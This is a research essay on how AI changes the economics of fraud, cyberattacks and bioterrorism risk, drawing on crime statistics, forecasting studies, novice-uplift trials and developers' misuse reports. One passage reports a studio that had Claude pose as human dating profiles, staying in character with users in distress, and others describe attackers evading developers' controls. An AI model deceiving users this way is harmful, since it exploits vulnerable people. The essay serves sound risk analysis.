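Many people have weak passwords or trust strangers too easily, yet most of them don't lose money in any given year. Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker usually can't tell in advance who is vulnerable, so he has to pay to try everyone, and he will attack only if the average person yields more than the attempt costs.

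A small drop in the cost of an attack can expose a very large group of people at once. Suppose 1 person in 200 uses a pet's name as a password, an attacker can make $100 from each such account, and finding out the name of someone's pet costs $1. He would make an average of 50 cents per person and spend $1, so he doesn't bother, and all the people with bad passwords are safe. If an AI agent could find the name for 10 cents, he would earn 40 cents per person after costs, and all of them would be at risk.

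Herley applied similar reasoning to scam emails in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending the emails takes little effort, but talking to people who reply takes a lot, and most people who reply to a convincing email eventually become suspicious and leave. An absurd story puts these people off at the start. The scammer gets fewer replies, but they come from the people most likely to pay.

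### What happens when AI makes attempts ten times cheaper

A hypothetical gang sends a million messages a month at 1 cent each. One recipient in 1,000 replies, and each reply costs the gang $40 in staff time. Of the 1,000 people who reply, 50 pay $2,000 each. The gang loses 40% of that money to launderers and frozen transfers.

| | Before AI | AI cuts message cost tenfold | AI also cuts reply cost tenfold | Same costs, ten times the messages |
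|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Cost of messages | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of replies | $40,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Victims' losses | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gang keeps | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $19,000 | $55,000 | $550,000 |

Cheaper messages alone add only $9,000 to profit, because the gang was spending most of its money on conversations. When AI takes over the conversations too, profit rises to 5.5 times its original level, but victims lose no more than before unless the gang expands.

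Whether the gang can expand depends on the next bottleneck. If its mules can move only $100,000 a month, it can't reach the last column, and sending more messages wastes money. But it can now offer the mules more, because its other costs have fallen from $50,000 to $5,000 for every $100,000 it steals. It could pay them up to 95% of the money before making a loss, compared with 50% before. Higher fees should attract more mules, which would gradually raise the limit.

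People could also start ignoring messages as they receive more of them. If all the gangs send ten times as many messages and the reply rate falls to a tenth, this gang still gets 1,000 replies. It spends $10,000 on messages and $4,000 on replies, leaving a profit of $46,000, which is less than if no gang had expanded. Herley and Florêncio made a related argument in 2008, comparing phishing to overfishing, where each additional boat reduces everyone else's catch.

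AI might also change who the victims are. Suppose a more believable message brought the gang 5,000 replies and 80 payments, instead of 1,000 replies and 50 payments. Before AI, answering 5,000 people would have cost $200,000, and the gang would have lost $114,000. With AI, it would make $75,000, more than the $55,000 from the less believable message. The gang would no longer have a reason to deter skeptical people, since some of them would pay.

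Some evidence suggests that scam attempts can grow faster than losses. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that partnered with UK Finance on its report, saw attempts rise by 62% in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into sending rose by 19% across the industry. Better detection could explain some of the rise in attempts, and the two figures cover different sets of banks.

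The main limit on ransomware has been victims' willingness to pay. Chainalysis found that the number of victims rose by 50% in 2025, while the share who paid fell from 63% to 29%. Verizon found a similar share, 31%, and a drop in the median payment from $150,000 to $139,875. Refusals hurt the gangs but don't necessarily reduce harm. A hospital that refuses to pay may still lose its systems for weeks, and a gang that earns less from each attack may respond by attacking more hospitals.

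### How much of the damage is due to AI?

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

The FBI applies the label to complaints that mention AI. This would include a fake fund that merely advertised an AI trading program, even if the criminals wrote every message themselves. It would miss a romance scam run entirely by a chatbot if the victim never suspected one, and the FBI says many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Actual losses from AI-enabled fraud could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. The Consumer Federation's figure of $6.3 billion is about seven times as large, the same ratio as for its overall total, so it has the same weakness and adds no independent evidence about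 AI.

Studies of corporate breaches report higher shares of AI use. Attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, according to IBM research described in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The same research put the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million.

None of these figures measures the damage that AI caused. A loss is AI-assisted if the criminal used AI at any point, but AI caused only the losses that wouldn't have happened without it. If a gang would have stolen $10 million with its old methods and steals $12 million with AI, all $12 million is AI-assisted but AI caused only $2 million of it. AI caused even less if a rival gang would have stolen some of that $2 million anyway.

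The distinction applies even to spectacular cases. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The deepfakes clearly helped, because he had been suspicious of the first email. But criminals had been stealing similar sums for years by impersonating executives, so a different trick might also have worked.

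Verizon's data suggest that in 2025 attackers mainly used AI for techniques that were already known. The median attacker in its AI data sought help with 15 documented techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved a technique with at most one known example. This is some evidence against AI having given criminals new abilities, but we can't infer much from it about the total damage, which also depends on how many companies criminals attack.

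Trends in total losses don't settle the question either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but they had risen by about 49% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Cryptocurrency, the growth of scam compounds and changes in reporting could all explain much of the increase since then.

All of this evidence is also slightly old. Verizon's data end in November 2025, and its analysts already saw signs in early 2026 that AI was doing more to find and exploit software flaws. If AI started causing a large share of the losses in 2026, the annual totals for 2025 would not show it.

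## How rare are mass-casualty attacks, and how far can so short a record be trusted?

The FBI receives about a million reports of online crime a year, so analysts know the crimes happen even if they disagree about the size of the losses. Chemical and biological attacks by people outside governments are rare enough that researchers can try to list every known case. None of those cases is a deliberate pandemic, so estimates of the probability of one must rely on smaller attacks, the absence of large ones, or expert opinion.

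### The record

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, searched public sources for twentieth-century cases in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or showed interest in a biological agent. His 2001 revision lists 180 confirmed cases, of which 137 were only threats or hoaxes. Criminals acquired and used an agent in 16 cases. Five terrorist groups used or tried to use an agent, and only one of them verifiably hurt anyone.

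The START consortium at the University of Maryland keeps a database of ideologically motivated CBRN events. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempts. They caused 546 known deaths, about 16 a year worldwide, and at least 5,845 injuries. Only 65 of the 284 caused known deaths from the weapon. Most involved chemicals. Just 28 involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison that can't spread from person to person.

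People with personal or financial motives can be just as deadly. START's separate database of criminal cases, which mostly covers 2014 to 2023, records 71 events and at least 64 deaths. Over a longer period, Binder finds 12 individuals who each killed five or more people, killing 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

These counts are minimums because both researchers relied on public sources. Carus notes that some poisoners choose biological agents hoping the death will look natural, so some successful murders are probably missing. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to overlook.

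Trends in such a short record can mislead. Carus found that 19 of his 27 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, and he expected deadlier attacks to follow. But at least 110 of the 153 cases of all kinds recorded for that decade were threats or hoaxes. Binder reports that ideological CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and that 2017 was the last year with more than ten such events.

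### Three attacks that could have been worse

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon, hoping to make residents too ill to vote in a local election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, according to Carus, but nobody died. Although the cult had a large commune and many followers, the toll stayed low, mainly because its members were not trying to kill anyone.

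Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death as part of a plan to seize control of Japan. Carus judged its resources comparable to those of some governments, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, and he found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which it rushed because it expected a police raid, killed at least 13 people.

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI suggested that he wanted to revive support for his vaccine research. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Anthrax doesn't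 normally spread between people, and some of the letters warned of the danger, which helped doctors treat those exposed. If the FBI was right, the sender had rare skill and access but no wish to kill on a large scale.

Carus identifies one other group that clearly wanted to cause mass death with disease. The two founders of R.I.S.E. hoped to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again, but they never carried out their plan.

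### What fifty quiet years can tell us

Suppose that some kind of attack has never happened in 50 years of records. The yearly chance could still be well above zero. If it were the same every year, and each year were independent of the others, then:

chance of 50 years without an attack = (1 − yearly chance)^50

If the yearly chance of an attack were about 6%, the chance of 50 years without one would be about 5%. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 6%, or one attack every 17 years. The rule of three gives the same answer. After *n* years without an event, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, and 3/50 is 6%.

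That is a limit, not a best guess. For a best guess, an analyst can combine the record with a prior, which is a description of what she believed before looking at it. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little, and here it has the same effect as adding half an event to the count:

estimated yearly rate = (events + 0.5) / years = 0.5 / 50 = 1%

Another common prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds a whole event and gives 2%. The choice of prior would hardly matter with hundreds of events, but with none, the estimate comes entirely from the amount added. A single attack would triple the Jeffreys estimate to 3%.

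Waiting for more data doesn't help much. By the rule of three, we would need 3,000 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below 0.1%.

### What counts as the same kind of event?

An analyst also has to decide which events to count and over what period. This choice, the reference class, can matter more than the statistics. The first three rows of the table use Binder's counts, and the last applies the Jeffreys prior and the rule of three to the same 35 years.

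| Event | Number in 35 years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological CBRN attack or attempt | 284 | 8.1 |
| The same, with a known death from the weapon | 65 | 1.9 |
| Ideological attack or attempt with a biological agent | 28 | 0.8 |
| Non-state biological attack that killed 1,000 people | 0 | 0.014, with an upper limit of 0.086 |

The rate in the first row is nearly 600 times the estimate in the last. At least 43% of the attacks in the first row took place during active insurgencies, and all of those since 2021 were in Ukraine or Russia. An estimate of the risk from a lone attacker in a peaceful country should probably leave most of these attacks out.

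A longer period lowers the estimate. No non-state group is known to have carried out a biological attack of that size since 1900, and those 125 or so years give an estimate of 0.4% a year, with an upper limit of 2.4%. But for most of that time nobody could order synthetic DNA, so the extra years are weak evidence about the present.

Including accidents raises the Jeffreys estimate. The influenza that spread around the world in 1977 killed perhaps 700,000 people. It was so similar to strains from around 1950 that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If so, there has been at least one human-caused pandemic in the past 50 years, and the estimate rises from 1% to 3%. Some people would also count COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed, and get 5%.

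### Heavy tails

Counting attacks also ignores how much they differ in size. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, so a few hundred measurements give a good idea of the tallest person in a city. Terrorist attacks are very different. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that the death tolls of attacks since 1968 follow a power law:

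share of attacks that kill at least *x* people = (*x* / *x*₀)^−(α − 1)

Here *x*₀ is the size at which the pattern begins, and α determines how quickly larger attacks become rarer. If α is 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are 25 times rarer than those that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. This decline is slower than under a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height well, where attacks far above the average would practically never happen.

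A power law may let researchers learn about the largest attacks from smaller ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this with the study of earthquakes, where the same physical process causes small and large quakes.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated the chance of an attack as large as that of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. They fitted a power law and alternative curves to 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and put the chance of at least one attack that large in those 40 years at 11% to 35%, or about 0.3% to 1.1% a year. On these figures, September 11 was unlikely in any given year but not a freak event. They also considered three scenarios for the following decade and found no significant change in the probability.

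The range is wide because a small change in the curve greatly changes how likely the most extreme events are. If α is 2.2, about 1 in 940 of the attacks that kill at least 10 people will kill at least 3,000, compared with about 1 in 9,200 if α is 2.6.

Researchers also disagree about whether the method is valid. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) introduces a published debate about it and notes that critics questioned whether attacks are independent and follow the same distribution. Attacks probably aren't fully independent, since one group may carry out several and governments tighten security after a bad one. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

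Whether the power law holds also depends on how attacks are grouped. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that it holds when attacks are separated by type of weapon, with a different α for each, but not when they are separated by region or tactic.

Extending the curve to a pandemic is even more doubtful, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. The attacks in START's main database killed fewer than two people each on average. One attack that killed 100,000 people would cause more than 180 times as many deaths as all the attacks recorded over the 35 years combined. An average calculated before such an attack would therefore be far too low, even though it would look well supported at the time.

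### What forecasters expect

Because the record is so thin, researchers have also asked people to estimate the risk. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain abilities.

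| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row combine protection against jailbreaks with a legal requirement for synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove nearly all the added risk. The study's 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave similar answers.

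Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts then implied that the risk had risen fivefold.

People surveyed later that year disagreed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The samples differed, so we can't infer that anyone changed their mind. But the result is a reason to doubt that conditional forecasts predict what people will believe once the condition is met.

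The forecasts behind the medians varied widely. The middle half of the 77 forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, or from one outbreak every 20,000 years to one every century. These figures include accidental leaks, so the risk from deliberate attacks alone must be lower.

The historical record is too short to settle the argument. Fifty years without such an outbreak would be 86% likely if the yearly chance were 0.3% and 47% likely if it were 1.5%, so their absence favors the lower figure by less than two to one.

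### Trials with novices

Part of the disagreement is about how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, which researchers can test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

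So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

The result surprised most of the people Parry and colleagues had surveyed. The median forecast was that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. In the first survey, the median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Respondents therefore expected the risk to grow more slowly than novices' success.

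The trial may understate what AI can do now. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, so many may not have used the models well. A later analysis of the participants' conversations found that the models often gave wrong advice, even on a step that needed no laboratory skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

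Other tests have found larger effects, mainly on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. It also reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

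Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that compared Reflection's model with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet, which made it closer to a test of marginal risk. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This is weak evidence of safety because the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

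None of these trials covers teams of experts, who would start much closer to success.

### Does history still apply when capability changes?

A strong objection to using past attacks at all is that violent non-state groups have, according to Binder, generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills. If AI supplies those skills, the years without a catastrophe mostly show how well a lack of skill used to prevent one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never a very secure barrier.

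The objection holds for the chance that an attempt succeeds. It is weaker against using history to estimate how many people will try, because AI affects what people can do more directly than what they want. Past attackers' choices suggest that difficulty wasn't the only thing holding them back. Untrained people have long been able to carry out simple but deadly chemical attacks, as the 12 individual killers show. Yet Clauset and Woodard's database contains about 330 deadly terrorist attacks a year, while START's contains about two a year with known deaths from a CBRN weapon. The databases cover different periods, but that can't explain such a large gap.

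However, terrorists may prefer guns and bombs simply because they are more reliable, and that preference could change if biological weapons became reliable too. Plotters do seem willing to switch in the other direction, since at least 12 of 32 CBRN plots that Binder lists as abandoned led to a plot with conventional weapons.

The number of serious attempts sets an upper limit on the number of successes. Aum and R.I.S.E. wanted to cause mass death with disease, and al-Qaeda, which worked on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001, would be a third such group. Three groups in about 125 years is one every 42 years, or 2.4% a year. If one such group in 100 succeeded, there would be a catastrophe about every 4,200 years. If AI made all of them succeed, there would be one every 42 years. The risk would be a hundred times higher with the same number of groups trying, but it couldn't rise further unless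 more groups tried.

This limit is uncertain because three events are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7% a year. The count also excludes people who gave up on an attack as too hard and might now try. But a rise in attempts would show up much sooner than a change in the rate of catastrophes. If serious attempts became ten times as common, a decade would include two or three on average, and the chance of none would be only 9%. Police would still have to discover the failed attempts, although anyone who planned an attack with a commercial AI model would also leave a record with its developer.

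## What do records of real AI misuse show about who misuses models and why?

When people misuse a commercial AI model, the company that runs it has a record of their conversations, and its investigators can sometimes work out what they wanted. The published cases include thieves, spies, propagandists, police agencies and weapons engineers. These cases are good evidence that each group uses AI, but developers choose which ones to publish, so they are a poor guide to how common each group is.

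### A study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published dataset covers accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, rather than sampling at random. Users whom Anthropic stopped at their first attempt would probably have left too little detail to include, so the study is likely to overrepresent persistent users. It would also leave out romance scammers who never tried to hack anything.

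Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About two thirds (560) sought help writing malware, while only 54 used a model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

Guru and colleagues calculated the score by adding three components: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added rather than multiplied so that one missing component wouldn't reduce the score to zero. A curious user who meant no harm but accidentally produced a self-spreading attack would still register as a concern. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the resulting score doesn't measure expected harm, which depends on whether anyone will attempt the crime.

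The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have been getting more out of AI, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of this data for Verizon's breach report, so the report's findings about AI-assisted attackers don't independently confirm the study.

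The study doesn't break the accounts down by motive, and we can't infer motive from the techniques. People used more than half of the accounts to seek help collecting data from victims' computers, which both a spy and an extortionist would want to do.

### Forty-four cases by motive

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more useful on motive. It describes 44 operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, if each AI company accused of copying Claude counts as one. The table sorts them by apparent motive.

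| Apparent aim | Cases | Who was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Money from victims | 4 | Extortionists, sellers of stolen accounts, a dating-app studio |
| Intelligence, through hacking | 2 | A Russian and a Chinese-speaking group |
| Exposure of political opponents | 1 | A lone hacktivist |
| Influence over public opinion | 9 | Governments, political movements, hired firms |
| Surveillance and related state work | 10 | Security agencies, contractors, a commercial surveillance vendor |
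| Conventional weapons | 6 | Engineers, a procurement manager, analysts |
| Biological research with possible weapons use | 5 | Working scientists |
| Material for training rival AI models | 7 | Chinese AI companies |

Only 4 of the 44 cases (9%) were conventional crimes for profit, whereas Verizon found a financial motive in 88% of breaches. The two sources cover different activities, but much of the gap probably comes from selection. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and most scams are not notable or novel. Three of the six hacking cases, which are the closest to what Verizon counts, were for profit.

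The 9% also depends on whose motive we count. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news websites and changed its political positions to suit each client. The clients wanted influence, but the agency presumably wanted the fee. If we add the three firms that sold influence or surveillance services and the seven AI companies seeking a commercial advantage, 14 of the 44 cases (32%) were about money.

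Espionage can be just as hard to classify. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group scouted foreign governments but carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China. Its members may have been working for the state, building a reputation, or both.

Anthropic concludes that criminal and state-sponsored hackers now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication, because AI gives both groups similar abilities. This is consistent with the 832-account study, which found that technical skill was a poor guide to risk.

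### Can one profit-seeker do severe harm?

A dating-app studio in China is the clearest case of one operator reaching many people. It built more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles users saw were Claude playing a character. The studio hired people for what Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. Users, mostly in the United States, paid to keep talking. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages.

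Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception wasn't visible within it. Some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies.

The scheme was large for a fraud but probably far from catastrophic. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost, but if the studio had reached 25,000 new people every two weeks for a year, it would have reached 650,000. If each lost $100, the total would be $65 million. Losses would reach $1 billion only if the average user lost about $1,500, which is a lot for an app that charges by the message.

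Data theft could come closer. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In other attacks, affiliates reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passenger records and stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims.

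One break-in at a shared supplier can harm hundreds of companies, so an ordinary crime can become a very large single incident. If the breach had cost each of the 200 customers $6 million, the average IBM found, the total would have been $1.2 billion, above the damage threshold in California's law. The true cost was probably much lower, because a company may not have to repair its own systems when a supplier loses some of its data. The law might not have covered the incident anyway, because Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole, which may count as meaningful human oversight.

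In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google describes the first attacker it had found using what it believes is an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker, identified as a cybercriminal in a summary from Google's threat team, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. This is one case, and the attack may never have happened, but it shows that someone seeking money can also want the kind of hacking ability that OpenAI's cyber threshold covers.

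### Harm without a financial motive

Some of the most harmful cases would add little to a count of financial losses. In spring 2026, one French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The people listed may not have lost any money, but they could face harassment or violence for years.

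A Russian-speaking group, which Anthropic links to state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. In July, Microsoft's threat researchers had already described how the group reached hotel guests.

The weapons cases include people who plainly meant to kill, though in war rather than through indiscriminate murder. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. In Russia, a small team of freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without a person's approval, and tested parts of the system on real hardware.

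### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 24, soon after these cases ended, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software, originally designed for authorized security testing, that lets AI models carry out many steps of a break-in. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

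The NCSC says AI makes attacks faster, more persistent, larger in scale and cheaper, but it doesn't attribute new kinds of attack to AI. The weaknesses were familiar, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements may be compatible, because the later one concerned attacks on familiar weaknesses. But they suggest that even a national agency can take weeks to recognize a change.

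The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) similarly reports that attackers have run AI-assisted campaigns worldwide since at least October, targeting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. (A presidential order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI based its warning on its own investigations and on reports from others. Its evidence is strongest for Artex, an attack tool that sometimes leaves its name in a victim's records. Other signs, such as very fast decisions and quick changes after a failed request, are weaker evidence of AI because conventional software can also work quickly.

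Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that America's cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Officials blamed technical faults for most of the outages that disrupted Microsoft services and federal agencies that autumn, so some of the season's most visible failures apparently involved neither AI nor hackers. The Agriculture Department, however, did report a security incident.

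These statements don't show how much of the rise came from people who wanted money. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, but it didn't name the groups behind the campaigns. Britain's NCSC judges in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. That fits Anthropic's cases, in which people mostly pursue familiar aims with fewer staff. The number of attackers could still grow as costs fall.

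The rise could also be somewhat smaller than it looks. The NCSC says these tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so investigators may notice an AI-assisted attack where they would have missed one by a patient human. Once agencies publicize a tool, more victims will also look for it and report it.

### What the records miss

Each developer sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages, but OpenAI would find it much harder to learn who paid them. Google has a somewhat wider view because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations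 at companies that hackers have attacked, as well as on use of Google's own Gemini models.

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. The NCSC named cheap open models as one source of AI for the autumn's attackers but didn't say how many used them, so it's unclear how much misuse developers' records miss. Open models also limit what banning a user can achieve. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic stopped his work with Claude, but this didn't stop the surveillance because the finished system runs on local models.

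Developers also catch careless people more easily. Several Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic and then named their employers in conversation with Claude. Anthropic warns that users who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, because skilled ones can make each request look harmless. Published cases may therefore make attackers look less competent than they are.

A company's records of misuse also depend on where it looks. Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran, so users there have to evade its controls to use its models, which gives investigators a reason to examine them. This probably increases the share of state-linked cases in its records. A scammer who lives in a country Anthropic serves, pays with a valid card and asks for polite emails gives investigators much less to notice.

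These biases don't all skew the records in the same direction. The records favor novel cases, so they underrepresent common fraud. They also miss some of the most dangerous people, because skilled users can disguise their aims. We can't correct for both biases without knowing how many people of each kind the developers missed.

### The absence of published biological plots

None of Anthropic's 44 cases involves a person who had clearly set out to cause mass death with disease. The five biology cases involve working scientists, most of whom have links to state institutions, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. One was planning research on bird flu that could help people recognize a dangerous strain in nature or create one. Anthropic's filters confined this researcher to its weakest models, which the company thinks gave only limited help.

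Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search could find government scientists but wasn't designed to find lone extremists.

We learn less from the absence of a plot in such a report if a real one would be unlikely to appear there. Suppose a plotter has a 1 in 3 chance of using a particular company's models, the company has a 1 in 2 chance of recognizing the plot, and it publishes half of the plots it recognizes, perhaps withholding the rest to protect police investigations. Each plot then has a 1 in 12 chance of becoming public. The chance of seeing no published case would be about 7% if there had been 30 plotters and about 77% if there had been three.

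On these invented numbers, the absence is fairly good evidence against dozens of plotters but very weak evidence against a few. Even three serious plots in nine months would be far above the historical rate of about one every 42 years. The absence is also stronger evidence about beginners than about experts, because a novice who asks openly for help killing people is relatively easy to recognize, while a trained virologist can describe the same work as vaccine research.

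## How do rare catastrophes and frequent crimes compare in expected harm?

We can't learn from developers' records how many people want to cause mass death, or from crime statistics how much of the damage is due to AI. Some researchers have still estimated both harms by breaking each one into smaller questions and relying on experts' estimates where data are missing. Their answers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but we can use them to work out how large the error would have to be to change which harm is larger.

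### Models of cyberattack

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favored attacks that have been common in the past, so they chose scenarios in almost the opposite way from a developer who starts with the worst case. For each attack, they first estimated the annual loss if criminals got little or no help from AI.

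They then split the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and taking over more of its computers, and assumed that every step has to work, so small improvements compound. An attack with four steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds 41% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds 66% of the time.

To estimate what AI changes, the researchers gave experts a set of hacking tasks and asked how attackers would fare with a model that could solve each one. Nine experts answered for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts. The researchers then ran simulations to combine the answers into an expected annual loss.

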